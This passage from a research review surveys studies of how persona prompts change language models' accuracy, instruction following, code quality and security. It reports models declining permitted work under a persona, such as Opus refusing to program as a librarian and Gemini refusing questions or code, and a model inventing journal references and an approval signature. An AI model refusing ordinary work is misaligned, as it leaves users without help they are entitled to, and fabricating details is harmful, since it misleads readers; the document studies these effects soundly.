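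Combining the two methods would give a more direct test. A researcher could give a coding agent a persona known to change its code, copy the session at regular intervals, and have each copy write the same function and answer a few questions about itself. The same session without a persona would be the baseline. If the code returned to the baseline as the persona faded, and a reminder restored both the persona and the code change, the side effect would depend on the persona's current strength. If the code stayed different after the persona had gone, the model would more likely be following the files it had already written.

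## How personas affect knowledge, reasoning and instruction following

Questions with known answers make spillover easy to measure, because researchers can compare how many the model gets right with and without the persona. Most studies ask each question in a fresh conversation, so they measure the persona's effect before drift weakens it.

### Early experiments

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, asked the small model Vicuna-13B to answer MMLU questions as if it were a particular kind of expert. The model scored higher as an expert in the question's field than as an expert in another field. But the study had no condition without a persona, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues later noted, so the result may mean only that a mismatched persona lowers scores.

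The same model also posed as people of different ages while playing a game with two slot machines whose average payouts were unknown. Earnings rose with the persona's age up to 20, and older personas spent fewer turns exploring. The same model played every persona, so the two-year-old's low earnings came from the portrayal rather than from a lack of ability.

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested four models with 19 demographic personas on 24 tests of knowledge and reasoning. ChatGPT-3.5 scored on average 33 per cent lower with the persona of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied person, although when asked directly it answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. In 58 per cent of its errors with the disabled persona, the model declined to answer. The rest were ordinary wrong answers, which a user could not have traced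 to the persona from a single reply. One of the three prompt wordings told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which invites it to guess those abilities. GPT-4-Turbo did better but still had significant drops in score with 42 per cent of the personas. Asking ChatGPT-3.5 to avoid stereotypes made little or no difference.

Occupations and family roles had much smaller effects. Zheng and colleagues tested their 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions with nine open models. No role significantly improved accuracy over asking the question alone, and some reduced it. Matching the role to the subject helped slightly. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy considerably, but programs designed to select it in advance often did no better than chance.

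Almost any set of prompts looks good if the best one for each question is chosen after the answers are known. For example, a model that guesses at random among four options has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Still, wording alone does not explain the differences between personas. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* found that behaviour varied more across 162 personas than across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" in all seven models tested.

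### Expert personas on difficult questions

MMLU is fairly easy for recent models, and an expert persona might help more with questions that a model often gets wrong. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Playing Pretend* with six models from OpenAI and Google. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, and 300 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They asked each question 25 times under each prompt. A typical expert prompt began "You are a world-class expert in" and named a field.

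On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved accuracy in any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas significantly helped only one of the six models, and the researchers recorded nine significant losses. The model that improved, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did so under five expert personas, including a gain of 8.9 percentage points as an engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model from the same family, showed no such gains. All conditions used a system prompt that called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so even the baseline had a mild persona.

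These results fit the persona selection model's prediction that an expert persona, which adds no knowledge, can only draw out ability the language model wasn't using. Lennart Meincke, one of the study's researchers, told Wharton's own publication, Knowledge at Wharton, that personas matter less now than people assumed when language models first appeared.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found small gains in accuracy from expert personas chosen to suit each question. A separate model read the question and named an expert at one of three levels of specialisation, from a broad field such as mathematics to a niche such as "properties of the ceiling function". Across nine models and 27 tasks, the two narrower levels significantly improved accuracy on average, while broad experts did not. Each step towards a narrower speciality added about 0.8 percentage points.

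The benefit varied a lot between models. With an expert persona at the middle level of specialisation, Llama 3.1 70B improved significantly on 37 per cent of the tasks and got worse on none. With the most specialised persona, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22 per cent of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

Some of the gain may come from naming the topic, because telling a model that it is an expert on the ceiling function also tells it what the question is about. Testing a prompt that names the topic without mentioning an expert would show how much the expert persona itself contributes.

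### Acting ignorant and declining to answer

A persona can also make a model act ignorant. Basil and colleagues tested personas including a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up" and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The four-year-old persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton. o4-mini did worse on GPQA Diamond under each of these three personas.

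This is hardly spillover, since failing at quantum chemistry is in character for a toddler. More surprisingly, some models answered about as well as usual while posing as a toddler. Gemini 2.5 Flash even gained 9.8 points on GPQA Diamond as the young child, which the researchers regard as a quirk of that model. The study made dozens of comparisons, so chance alone could produce one or two odd results.

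The persona's level of education had a similar but weaker effect in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiments. Each level above "uneducated" raised scores by about 0.7 points on average, though the graduate-level persona did not fit the pattern. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the persona's education in 51 to 88 per cent of tasks. Smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no relationship.

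An expert persona can also stop a model from answering. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a persona from the wrong field, such as an economist for a physics question, it declined to answer an average of 10.56 times out of 25, usually citing a lack of expertise. The economist prompt described deep knowledge of economics but did not rule out knowing physics, so the refusals are a clear case of spillover.

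Such refusals lower a model's score even when it could have answered correctly. The developer could add "Answer questions outside your field as well as you can" to the prompt. This would probably help less with a model that attempts every question but imitates a toddler's mistakes, because the instruction doesn't specify that the toddler should know the answers.

### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that prompts such as "Your name is Gustavo" and "Your favorite color is green" often changed accuracy, even though a name or a favourite colour gives a model no reason to act ignorant or decline to answer. These details had a significant effect on 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail. The largest losses were almost 30 percentage points.

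These figures come from the worst-scoring name or colour on each task, so they exaggerate the typical effect. A separate analysis of all the names and colours still found a significant average loss compared with no persona. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 70B was among the most sensitive, with colours affecting 59 per cent of its tasks.

The cause is unclear. A personal name may move the model away from the default assistant and towards an ordinary person, who would know less. Any irrelevant sentence might also do the same harm, but the experiment had no neutral sentence, such as "Today is Tuesday", to test this. The nine models date from 2024, so the effect may be a different size in current ones. A company that names its chatbot could easily repeat its accuracy tests with the name in the prompt.

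### The MMLU loss and the claim about coding

Some evidence suggests that even a relevant expert persona can interfere with recall. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six fairly small open models with personas of three lengths. In their main MMLU comparison, accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 per cent with a minimal persona such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3 per cent with a description of about 150 tokens.

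Refusals and rambling answers cannot explain this loss, because the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the letters A, B, C and D instead of asking them to write answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona may activate an "instruction-following mode" that interferes with factual recall.

The size of the loss depended heavily on the model. With expert personas, Mistral 7B fell only from 59.8 to 58.4 per cent, whereas Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.4 to 46.3 per cent. Llama's score on social science dropped from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing. The persona for those questions was just a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant", and with the same persona Llama scored 68.0 per cent on miscellaneous subjects. Lost knowledge alone should not push a score below guessing, so the persona may have had another effect, such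 as making the model favour one answer letter whatever the question.

Some news stories reported the 3.6-point drop on MMLU as a drop in coding accuracy. TechRadar's *Stop telling AI it's an expert programmer* did not give that figure, but its headline also presented a study of many kinds of expert as being about programmers.

The study's coding result comes from a different test, MT-Bench, which has only ten coding questions. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 without running the code, which gives weaker evidence about programming than running it would. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, but the second score has a margin of error of about 1.0. Scores also fell in Llama and Mistral, but rose in two models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In those two models, randomly chosen personas helped almost as much as the expert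 programmer persona, so the extra text may have mattered more than the expertise.

Personas could also reduce accuracy on simple reasoning. Without a persona, Mistral correctly gave 35/36 as the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. With a mathematician persona, it incorrectly counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

Hu and colleagues also found benefits. In their main comparison, expert personas raised MT-Bench scores by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, partly because the answers had a clearer structure. A "Safety Monitor" persona increased refusals on one set of jailbreak prompts from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent, though the model was prompted to refuse such requests.

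They conclude that expert personas consistently help with style, format and safety, but in their own tests, expert personas lowered Mistral's average score in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and role-play.

### Deeper answers that are harder to read

In open-ended questions, an expert persona can change an answer considerably without making it more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. They compared answers given with no role, with a short generic role such as "You are an expert economist", and with a detailed role that software chose from a list of 38 to suit the question.

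| Average rating | No role | Generic expert | Detailed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| All six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The overall averages barely differ because the gain in depth nearly offsets the loss in clarity. The detailed prompts were designed to encourage professional terminology, which explains some of the loss in clarity.

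Detailed roles did slightly better than no role on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, but worse on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. A doctor's caution may benefit a person with chest pain, but plain language is more useful to someone trying to understand inflation.

Ji and colleagues found a similar gain in depth with newer models and real user requests. Adding a role such as "as a data scientist" raised expert depth by about 0.4 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale in six of eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant change.

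Longer answers account for part of this gain, which was about half as large among pairs of Qwen answers with similar lengths. The gain also depended on the judge model. For the same 200 pairs of answers, it was 0.28 to 0.37 points with three judges but only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. The judges' ratings also differed on whether the persona made the answers more or less correct, which again suggests that a role brings out more detail without adding knowledge.

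The additional detail can be false. One user asked for a professional case study of a named patient that referred to images. Without a persona, the model refused, partly because the images did not exist. With a "Medical Researcher" persona, it wrote the case study and later added unsupported journal references and an approval signature from a supposed chief of orthotic engineering. In this case the persona made the model more willing to help, the opposite of its effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

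Ji and colleagues examined 321 answers in which the largest Qwen model, prompted with a persona, included unsupported details. About a third of these details were statistics, and a quarter were named entities such as people or organisations. The researchers did not check the details against outside sources, so some may have been true. In the Qwen models, the persona's effect on unsupported detail disappeared after the researchers adjusted for answer length, so the persona apparently increased such detail by making answers longer.

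### Opposite results on instruction following

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a persona helps a model follow instructions. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) reported gains under every personality tested, while Ji and colleagues reported large losses in every model they tested. Both used the strict checks from IFEval, a test in which a program determines whether an answer obeys rules such as "use no commas".

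| | Chen and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they induced the persona | Changed the activity of neurons linked to a trait | Added a role to the request |
| Models | Four from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Eight, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash |
| Tasks | IFEval's own prompts | Real requests with IFEval rules added |
| Accuracy without the persona | 34–48% | 75–89% |
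| Change with the persona | +10.9 to +15.1 points | −17 to −30 points |

Chen and colleagues changed a model's personality by altering the activity of its neurons rather than by using persona prompts. For each of five personality traits, they found one group of neurons that was more active in text showing a high level of the trait and another that was more active in text showing a low level. They then amplified one group and suppressed the other while the model wrote. A high and a low setting for each trait gave ten personalities.

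All ten settings improved instruction following, including opposites such as high and low extraversion. The gains therefore probably come from something the settings share, most obviously the disturbance to the network, rather than from particular traits. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would test this.

The low baseline scores also suggest this. Without steering, Qwen2.5 14B scored lower on IFEval than the 7-billion-parameter version (41.4 against 44.6 per cent), although it did better on the study's five other tests. The unsteered models may have been losing marks for something unrelated to ability, such as continuing to write after finishing an answer. Steering could have raised the scores just by preventing this.

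Steering toward any of the ten personalities also reduced accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Low extraversion reduced it by 39.5 points. This fits the evidence from *Mind the Performance Gap* that steering can damage a model in ways that prompting it to act the same way does not.

Ji and colleagues' study is a better guide to persona prompts because its models were more recent and the two versions of each opening request differed only in the role. Its result also agrees with the earlier 100-round experiment, in which fictional characters mostly scored below the baseline on IFBench.

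The losses were greatest for rules that apply throughout an answer, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words, and for required closing phrases. They were smaller for rules about titles and section headings. One user asked for a regular expression, a text search pattern, to find mentions of a "13th month" salary in German, and banned commas. Without a persona, the model returned only the pattern. When given the role of analyst, it began "As an analyst," and added an explanation with more commas. The answer included a note that the pattern contained no commas, so the model had applied the rule to the code but not to the text around it.

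Adjusting for length barely changed the result, even though each extra sentence is another chance to break a rule. The kind of text a role adds may matter more than the amount, because even a short professional introduction can break a rule about commas or opening words. A user could reduce the problem by saying that the rule covers the whole reply, including any explanation.

Without a role, the eight models obeyed all the rules in 75 to 89 per cent of requests. With a role, they all did so in only 52 to 60 per cent, although they differ greatly in size and ability. Perhaps the same combinations of role and rule are difficult for every model. The similar scores could also come from a flaw in how the researchers constructed the requests with roles, so an independent repeat with new requests would be valuable.

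### Keeping the manner without the errors

A persona can improve an answer's style while harming its content. To separate the two effects, Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried having models answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. They also tried telling models that irrelevant details should not affect the quality of their work. Both methods, alone or together, made smaller models worse. In the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, they reduced the harm from irrelevant details such as names and colours while preserving the benefits of expert personas. Revising an existing answer also made the models less faithful to personas with little education, presumably because the prompt already contained the correct answer.

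Another approach is to choose a persona for each question. Chen and colleagues looked up the most similar question in a set of past results and recommended every personality that had answered it correctly. On GPQA, this appeared to raise accuracy from 42.0 to 52.3 per cent. But they counted a new question as correct if any recommended personality got it right, which has the same problem as choosing the best of Zheng and colleagues' roles in hindsight. A user would still have to decide which answer to trust. The test also had only 44 questions.

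Hu and colleagues built a more practical system, PRISM, which learns when a persona is useful. The model writes its own practice requests and answers each one with and without a suitable expert persona. It then compares the two answers in both orders, to avoid favouring whichever comes first. If the persona answer wins both comparisons, it becomes a training example for a small set of additional weights. The system also trains a switch that turns those weights on or off for each new request.

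In Qwen2.5 7B, PRISM raised the average across all the tests from 71.8 to 73.5 and left MMLU accuracy unchanged at 71.7 per cent. Its switch turned the persona on for 73 to 78 per cent of the safety prompts but only about 6 per cent of the MMLU questions, so it protected factual accuracy mostly by not using the persona. A developer who can recognise factual requests could do the same without training by leaving the persona out of those prompts.

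## How personas affect code

Code is easier to grade than most writing because a computer can run it and check the results. A persona therefore can't raise the score just by making the model sound like an expert, though it might when another model is the judge, as in Hu and colleagues' tests of PRISM.

### The librarian who declined to program

Salomon and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks under four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the others were biographies of Maya, an engineer who likes clear structure; Ron, an engineer who distrusts complexity; and Linnea, the librarian, whose biography doesn't mention programming. In four tasks the model had to tidy up a working but tangled program, in four it had to fix a bug, and in four it had to write a new program to a specification. Half the tasks were in Python and half in TypeScript. Each model did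 every task five times under each prompt, and the researchers ran each program against 8 to 11 tests.

| System prompt | Opus 4.8: share of tests passed | Opus 4.8: change in length | GPT-5.5: share of tests passed | GPT-5.5: change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.92 | – | 0.97 | – |
| Maya | 0.87 | +16% | 0.96 | −3% |
| Ron | 0.90 | −30% | 0.96 | −25% |
| Linnea | 0.67 | −20% | 0.95 | −9% |

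As Linnea, Opus disclaimed programming expertise in 55 of 60 answers, usually at the start. Twelve answers contained no code. In one of them, Opus wrote, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk," and offered to find some books and a database tutorial instead. GPT-5.5 gave no disclaimers and wrote the code in every answer except one, which was blank and had reached the length limit.

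Linnea's biography does not tell the model to decline anything, so Opus apparently inferred that a librarian would not know how to program. The persona selection model predicts this kind of inference. Every request also ended with an instruction to provide the code as a complete code block, so a plain request for code is not always enough to overcome a persona. Changing the character might work better, as with the ship's cook who went to night school, but the researchers did not try this.

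The theory explains less well why GPT-5.5 behaved so differently. Salomon and colleagues suggest that the persona competes with a trained habit of helping by writing code, and that the habit is stronger in GPT-5.5. They add that other explanations fit equally well, such as Opus having had more training in role-play. GPT-5.5 may also have been playing a librarian who can program, but its answers don't show whether it was.

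### Declining to code and coding badly

An answer without code scored zero, so the fall from 0.92 to 0.67 combines a change in willingness with a change in competence. Sixty answers averaging 0.671 add up to about 40.3 points. All of those points came from the 48 answers that contained code, which therefore averaged about 0.84. The fall then splits as follows:

fall = (12/60) × 0.922 + (48/60) × (0.922 − 0.839) ≈ 0.184 + 0.066 = 0.25

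Roughly three quarters of the fall came from answers without code (the first term) and one quarter from weaker code (the second term).

This split wrongly relies on the answers without code being spread evenly over the tasks. All 12 came from three of the four tasks that asked for a new program, with five on each of the two TypeScript tasks and two on one of the Python tasks. When the request included existing code to tidy up or repair, Opus always returned some code. Perhaps a librarian who edits someone else's program is a more plausible character than one who writes a program from scratch, or perhaps code in the request makes code in the answer more likely.

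How much of the fall comes from declining depends on how well Opus does on those three tasks under the neutral prompt. If it would have passed every test on them, declining accounts for four fifths of the fall. If all the marks Opus lost under the neutral prompt were on those tasks, declining accounts for only about half. The higher figure seems more likely, because the tasks do not look difficult. GPT-5.5 passed every test on them as Linnea, and so did Opus in the three answers where it wrote the Python program.

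The evidence for weaker code is more limited. About 70 per cent of the marks that Opus lost in answers with code came from two debugging tasks, on which it averaged 0.38 and 0.55. When prompted as Linnea, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and 0.73 on these tasks, lower than on most of the others, so they may be hard under any prompt. With five answers to each task, a couple of unlucky attempts could explain much of the apparent loss of competence.

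Disclaimers seem to have been a poor guide to the quality of the code that followed. Answers with a disclaimer averaged 0.65, and the five answers without one averaged 0.87. But the first group included all 12 answers that contained no code. Excluding those 12, answers with a disclaimer averaged about 0.84.

If Linnea mostly declines to write new programs, a company could keep the character and send only those requests to a model without it.

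### What the engineers changed

Neither engineer persona improved the code on either model. Opus passed slightly fewer tests as Maya and as Ron than under the neutral prompt, but the differences were too uncertain to confirm or rule out a loss. The neutral scores of 0.92 and 0.97 left little room for improvement. An engineer persona might still help with harder problems, but this experiment could not have detected that.

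The engineer personas did change how Opus wrote. Ron's answers were 30 per cent shorter, and the five programs he wrote for each task were more similar in structure. Maya's answers were 16 per cent longer, and her programs were no more alike than those from the neutral prompt. Opus sometimes wrote as if it had professional experience, with remarks such as "in my experience, files like this are usually mostly-good".

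GPT-5.5 also wrote 25 per cent shorter answers as Ron. Both models may simply have followed the hint about short code in Ron's biography. Linnea's biography had no such hint, and only Opus changed much as Linnea, which would fit this explanation. Removing the hint, or testing it without the rest of the biography, would show how much of the effect came from it.

A shorter program is better only for some purposes. Ron's answers used a third fewer tokens, but a team that has to maintain the program for years might prefer Maya's extra structure, which earned no credit in the tests.

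### How far the librarian result goes

Before collecting data, Salomon and colleagues registered a prediction that personas would affect the two models differently, along with the analysis they would use to test it. They did not predict the disclaimers or the refusals, but noticed them in the answers and then wrote a program to count them. The counts therefore describe this one experiment and do not test a prediction. The librarian was also the only persona who was not an engineer, and only one model declined to code.

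A further weakness is that the study used only twelve tasks, and five answers to one task are not five independent pieces of evidence about programming in general. In the registered analysis, the personas' effect on test scores differed very clearly between the two models. When the researchers accounted for the grouping of answers by task, that difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.116, above even the usual 0.05 threshold). The difference between the models in the personas' effect on visible length remained significant.

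This is to be expected when two tasks account for ten of the twelve refusals. Opus did refuse in twelve of 60 answers, while GPT-5.5 refused in none of 59, but how often Opus would refuse on a different set of programming tasks is much less certain. It might never refuse if all the tasks were bug fixes, and might refuse more than one time in five if they all called for new programs.

### When the description is of the user

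A model with no persona of its own may still write different code if the prompt describes the user. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B that they were assisting a developer with a particular background. The 18 backgrounds combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience. Each model attempted 1,055 competition-style Python problems with each background and with a neutral prompt, which produced over 35,000 programs.

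Gemini solved 67.6 per cent of the problems under the neutral prompt and, on average, 1.54 percentage points fewer with a description. But GPT-OSS-120B did better with a description, solving between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more than the 36.7 per cent it solved under the neutral prompt.

Gemini's scores fell with all 18 descriptions, but the harm is less certain than this suggests because the researchers compared every description with the same single run of the neutral prompt. If that run happened to score unusually high, all 18 descriptions would look harmful. Only one fall was significant after the researchers corrected for making 18 comparisons, a drop of 3.6 points for a non-binary junior developer from India. Even with that description, Gemini solved 40 problems that it had failed under the neutral prompt, while failing 78 that it had solved.

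GPT-OSS's gain may have little to do with the quality of its code. The model often reached its length limit while still reasoning and gave no answer. This happened on 275 problems under the neutral prompt, but on an average of about 203 with a description. The reported accuracies are shares of all 1,055 problems, so missing answers apparently count as failures. The descriptions reduced missing answers by about 72, more than the average gain of about 48 correct problems. Among the problems it answered, GPT-OSS was right about 50 per cent of the time under the neutral prompt and 51 per cent with a description. That comparison is rough, because most of the missing answers were on hard problems, but it suggests that the descriptions mainly helped the model to finish.

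The clearest change was in the maintainability of Gemini's programs, measured by an index that uses a program's length and complexity to estimate how easily somebody could modify it later. Gemini's programs averaged 75.6 under the neutral prompt, 71 to 73 under senior developer personas and 66 to 70 under junior ones. The researchers call these effects negligible in the paper's abstract, but in the detailed results they class most of the effects for junior developers as medium and two as large. GPT-OSS showed no significant change.

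Some of Gemini's decline may be an artefact of the index. A third of Gemini's responses included text in the developer's own language, and Gupta and colleagues point out that such text could add lines to a program and so lower its score. About two thirds of the responses contained a greeting suited to the user's nationality, such as "Olá". The researchers tried five ways of describing the user and chose the one that produced the most visible references to the user's background, so a passing mention of nationality in a chatbot's stored notes might have less effect.

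### Personalities chosen for each problem

The best-known claim that a personality improves code comes from a study of older models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Personality-Guided Code Generation Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o read each programming problem and describe the personality of a programmer suited to it. The descriptions used the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people into 16 types such as INTJ. A model then wrote the program while playing that programmer. In the comparison condition, the model played a programmer without a personality.

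Pass rates rose in 23 of 28 combinations of model and problem set. GPT-4o mini had the largest gain, from 69.3 to 82.2 per cent on a set of simple Python problems. Five of the seven models gained around 10 points or more on that set. But on a corrected version of the set, with better-formed problems and far more tests, GPT-4o mini gained only 2.3 points. DeepSeek-Coder V2, one of the strongest models in the study, lost 4 to 5 points on each of two other sets.

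A follow-up test with one model, Qwen-Long, makes it doubtful that personality was the cause. When the model had the same personality type for every problem, it solved between 65.7 and 68.4 per cent of them, depending on the type. It solved 68.4 per cent without a personality and 80.8 per cent with a description written for each problem.

Guo and colleagues conclude that diverse personalities help because different types solve different problems, but their figures suggest that this explains little of the gain. GPT-4o chose mostly two types, INTJ and ISTJ. Qwen-Long solved 62.1 per cent of the problems as both types, another 4.5 per cent only as INTJ, and another 4.5 per cent only as ISTJ. Even choosing the better of the two types for every problem would therefore have solved only 71.1 per cent, well below 80.8 per cent.

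The descriptions may have helped because GPT-4o wrote them after reading the problem, and its explanation of why a certain programmer would do well could have included hints about what the problem required. Qwen-Long scored only 65.5 per cent with a fixed set of 16 general descriptions written without reference to any problem. But hints cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini still rose to 80.1 per cent when the prompt named the chosen type without describing it. To separate the effect of hints from that of the persona, researchers could ask GPT-4o to comment on each problem at similar length without describing a person.

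The choice of personality scheme also mattered more than one would expect if personality itself were the cause. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the Big Five, the scheme most psychologists use, GPT-4o mini scored 69.0 per cent, no better than without a personality. It would be unwise to expect the 2024 gains from a current model without testing it.

### Moods and working habits

Giving models a personality can change how they work together even when it does not improve the result. *Agents with Feelings?* (Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed, 2026) tested teams in which one copy of a model planned a program, another wrote it and a third reviewed it. All three shared one of 54 combinations of personality and mood, and the reviewer could send the program back up to three times. The study used four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 282 problems.

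The best combination beat the worst by 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points, depending on the model, though some gap would appear by chance among 54 combinations. There was no sign that any personality worked well across models. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the combinations was 0.049, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The best combination for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model was cheerful, while the best for the largest Qwen model was sad.

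As a baseline, the researchers asked each model to describe its usual personality, then assigned it that personality. In the smallest model, 38 of the 54 combinations beat this baseline. In the largest, only one did, by two problems. The largest model may have had less unused ability for a personality to draw out, as the persona selection model would predict. But the baseline was itself a persona, so the experiment cannot show whether any personality was better than none.

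The effect on working habits was easier to see. Reviewers on fearful teams sent programs back on 76.7 per cent of problems, compared with 58.7 per cent for happy teams. Reviewers on highly conscientious teams did so on 74.8 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for teams low in conscientiousness. The extra revisions used more tokens without producing consistently better programs. Fearful teams were slightly less likely to solve a problem than happy teams, and highly conscientious teams were slightly less likely to solve one than teams low in conscientiousness.

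A company that describes its coding assistant as anxious to please could plausibly find that it rewrites programs that already work. Testing only the final code would not reveal these unnecessary rewrites.

### Security

Personas meant to make code safer usually mention security, so any improvement is intended, not spillover. A separate question is whether the persona does more than a plain instruction. Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, tested both on 202 Python tasks chosen because they tend to produce insecure programs. They generated each program ten times and checked it with two automatic scanners. The table gives the percentage of programs in which both scanners found the expected weakness.

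| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.97 | 7.65 | 7.43 |
| "You are a developer who is very security-aware…" | 6.44 | 4.06 | 3.27 |
| "Act as a software security expert…" | 5.99 | 4.95 | not tested |
| "Generate secure Python code…" | 6.93 | 4.16 | not tested |
| An instruction to avoid all known types of weakness | 6.63 | 4.60 | 3.61 |

The security-aware developer persona reduced these weaknesses by 47 per cent in GPT-4o mini and 56 per cent in GPT-4o, but increased them by 7.9 per cent in GPT-3.5. It did only slightly better than the plain instructions. In GPT-4o mini, the simple request for secure code did better than the security expert persona. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from mentioning security, with the persona adding little.

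The reduction was also much smaller when Bruni and colleagues counted every problem that either scanner reported. The security-aware developer persona then reduced GPT-4o's average by 14 per cent, from 1.27 to 1.09 problems per program. The persona did not seem to stop programs from working. On a separate set of ordinary programming problems, GPT-4o mini passed 86.7 per cent with it and 86.8 per cent without it. Asking the model to review and then improve its own code removed more weaknesses than the persona did, but it lowered GPT-4o mini's pass rate by about 10 percentage points.

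Earlier experiments were less favourable to personas. In *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024), a persona reduced weaknesses per program in GPT-3 from 0.60 to 0.53, while simply asking for secure code reduced them to 0.49. In a second GPT model, the persona made no difference, but asking for secure code again helped. *Ocassionally Secure* (2024) reports that a security-minded persona often led Google's Gemini to refuse to provide any code, so refusals are not limited to characters who cannot program. When asked repeatedly, Gemini did write code, but it had more weaknesses than the code it wrote under an ordinary persona.

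Recent evidence on plain security instructions gives little reason to expect a persona to make code much more secure. *Broken by Default* (2026) compared five models on 50 tasks with and without a system prompt telling them to follow good security practice. With the prompt, the share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent, and in Llama 3.3 70B it rose by two percentage points. Weaknesses in how programs allocate memory hardly changed in any of the models. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reviews several such experiments, finds mixed evidence, and calls the benefit of security instructions an open question.

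It is harder to say whether an unrelated persona makes code less secure. Gupta and colleagues scanned all their programs and found no systematic pattern across the 18 user descriptions. But the scanner reported only 40 problems, all minor, in about 20,000 Gemini programs. Competition puzzles rarely involve passwords, databases or web pages, so they offer few chances to make a dangerous mistake. A fairer test would give an unrelated persona, such as Linnea, the kind of tasks that Bruni and colleagues used.

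### Coding agents and longer tasks

Most of these experiments tested models on writing a single program. No published experiment seems to have measured the work of a coding agent with a persona through a long session.

Personas seem to have modest effects on shorter agent tasks. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) assigned demographic identities to agents. Their scores typically changed by 2 to 5 per cent when the task was to operate a computer or query a database, and changed more on some other kinds of task.

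Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, tried a more extreme character by telling all three agents on a team that they were very unkind, uncooperative and selfish. The team then developed a game in up to five rounds of planning, discussion and coding. With Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Grok-3, disagreement rose from 2 per cent or less of the agents' communication to about half.

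The prompt harmed the programs less than it harmed the conversation. A judge model counted the milestones each team completed, and the number fell significantly only for Grok-3, from 14.4 to 10.9. Claude Sonnet 4 completed as many as before. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1 completed somewhat fewer, but with only five tasks the differences could be due to chance. When the agents had to develop research ideas instead, the same prompt cut GPT-4o's milestones from 10.5 to 3.5.

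Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference to what the teams produce. A program has to follow strict syntax rules however rudely the agents discuss it, while a research proposal depends more directly on the discussion. This explanation is reasonable for programs that a few agents can write in five rounds, but larger projects depend more on plans and explanations, and the hostile teams' planning got worse in all four models.

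The longer tests that mention personas mostly give them to the user rather than the model. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) simulates users such as students, managers and company founders in long coding sessions, and *SWE-Journey* (2026) has four kinds of user, from a person who cannot program to a software architect. Both measure how well an assistant serves different people. Ding and colleagues used CONTEXTECHO to measure drift in long coding sessions, but they gave the model no persona.

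Even if a persona fades during a long session, its early effects could still matter. For example, if an agent declines to write the first file, the later steps have nothing to build on and the whole project could fail.

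## How personas affect values and conduct

Running a program shows whether it works, but not whether the model told the truth about testing it. To measure values and conduct, researchers mostly ask a model questions and score what it writes or which option it picks. This method can cover many traits at once, but it is somewhat removed from real work.

### A grid of 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues induced one trait at a time and measured the effect on 23 others. The traits include power-seeking, sycophancy, honesty and humility, cooperation, care for the user, appetite for risk, claiming to be sentient and complying with harmful requests. The results form a grid, with a row for each induced trait and a column for each measured trait. The diagonal shows whether the model took on the intended trait, and the other cells show spillover into the traits that weren't induced.

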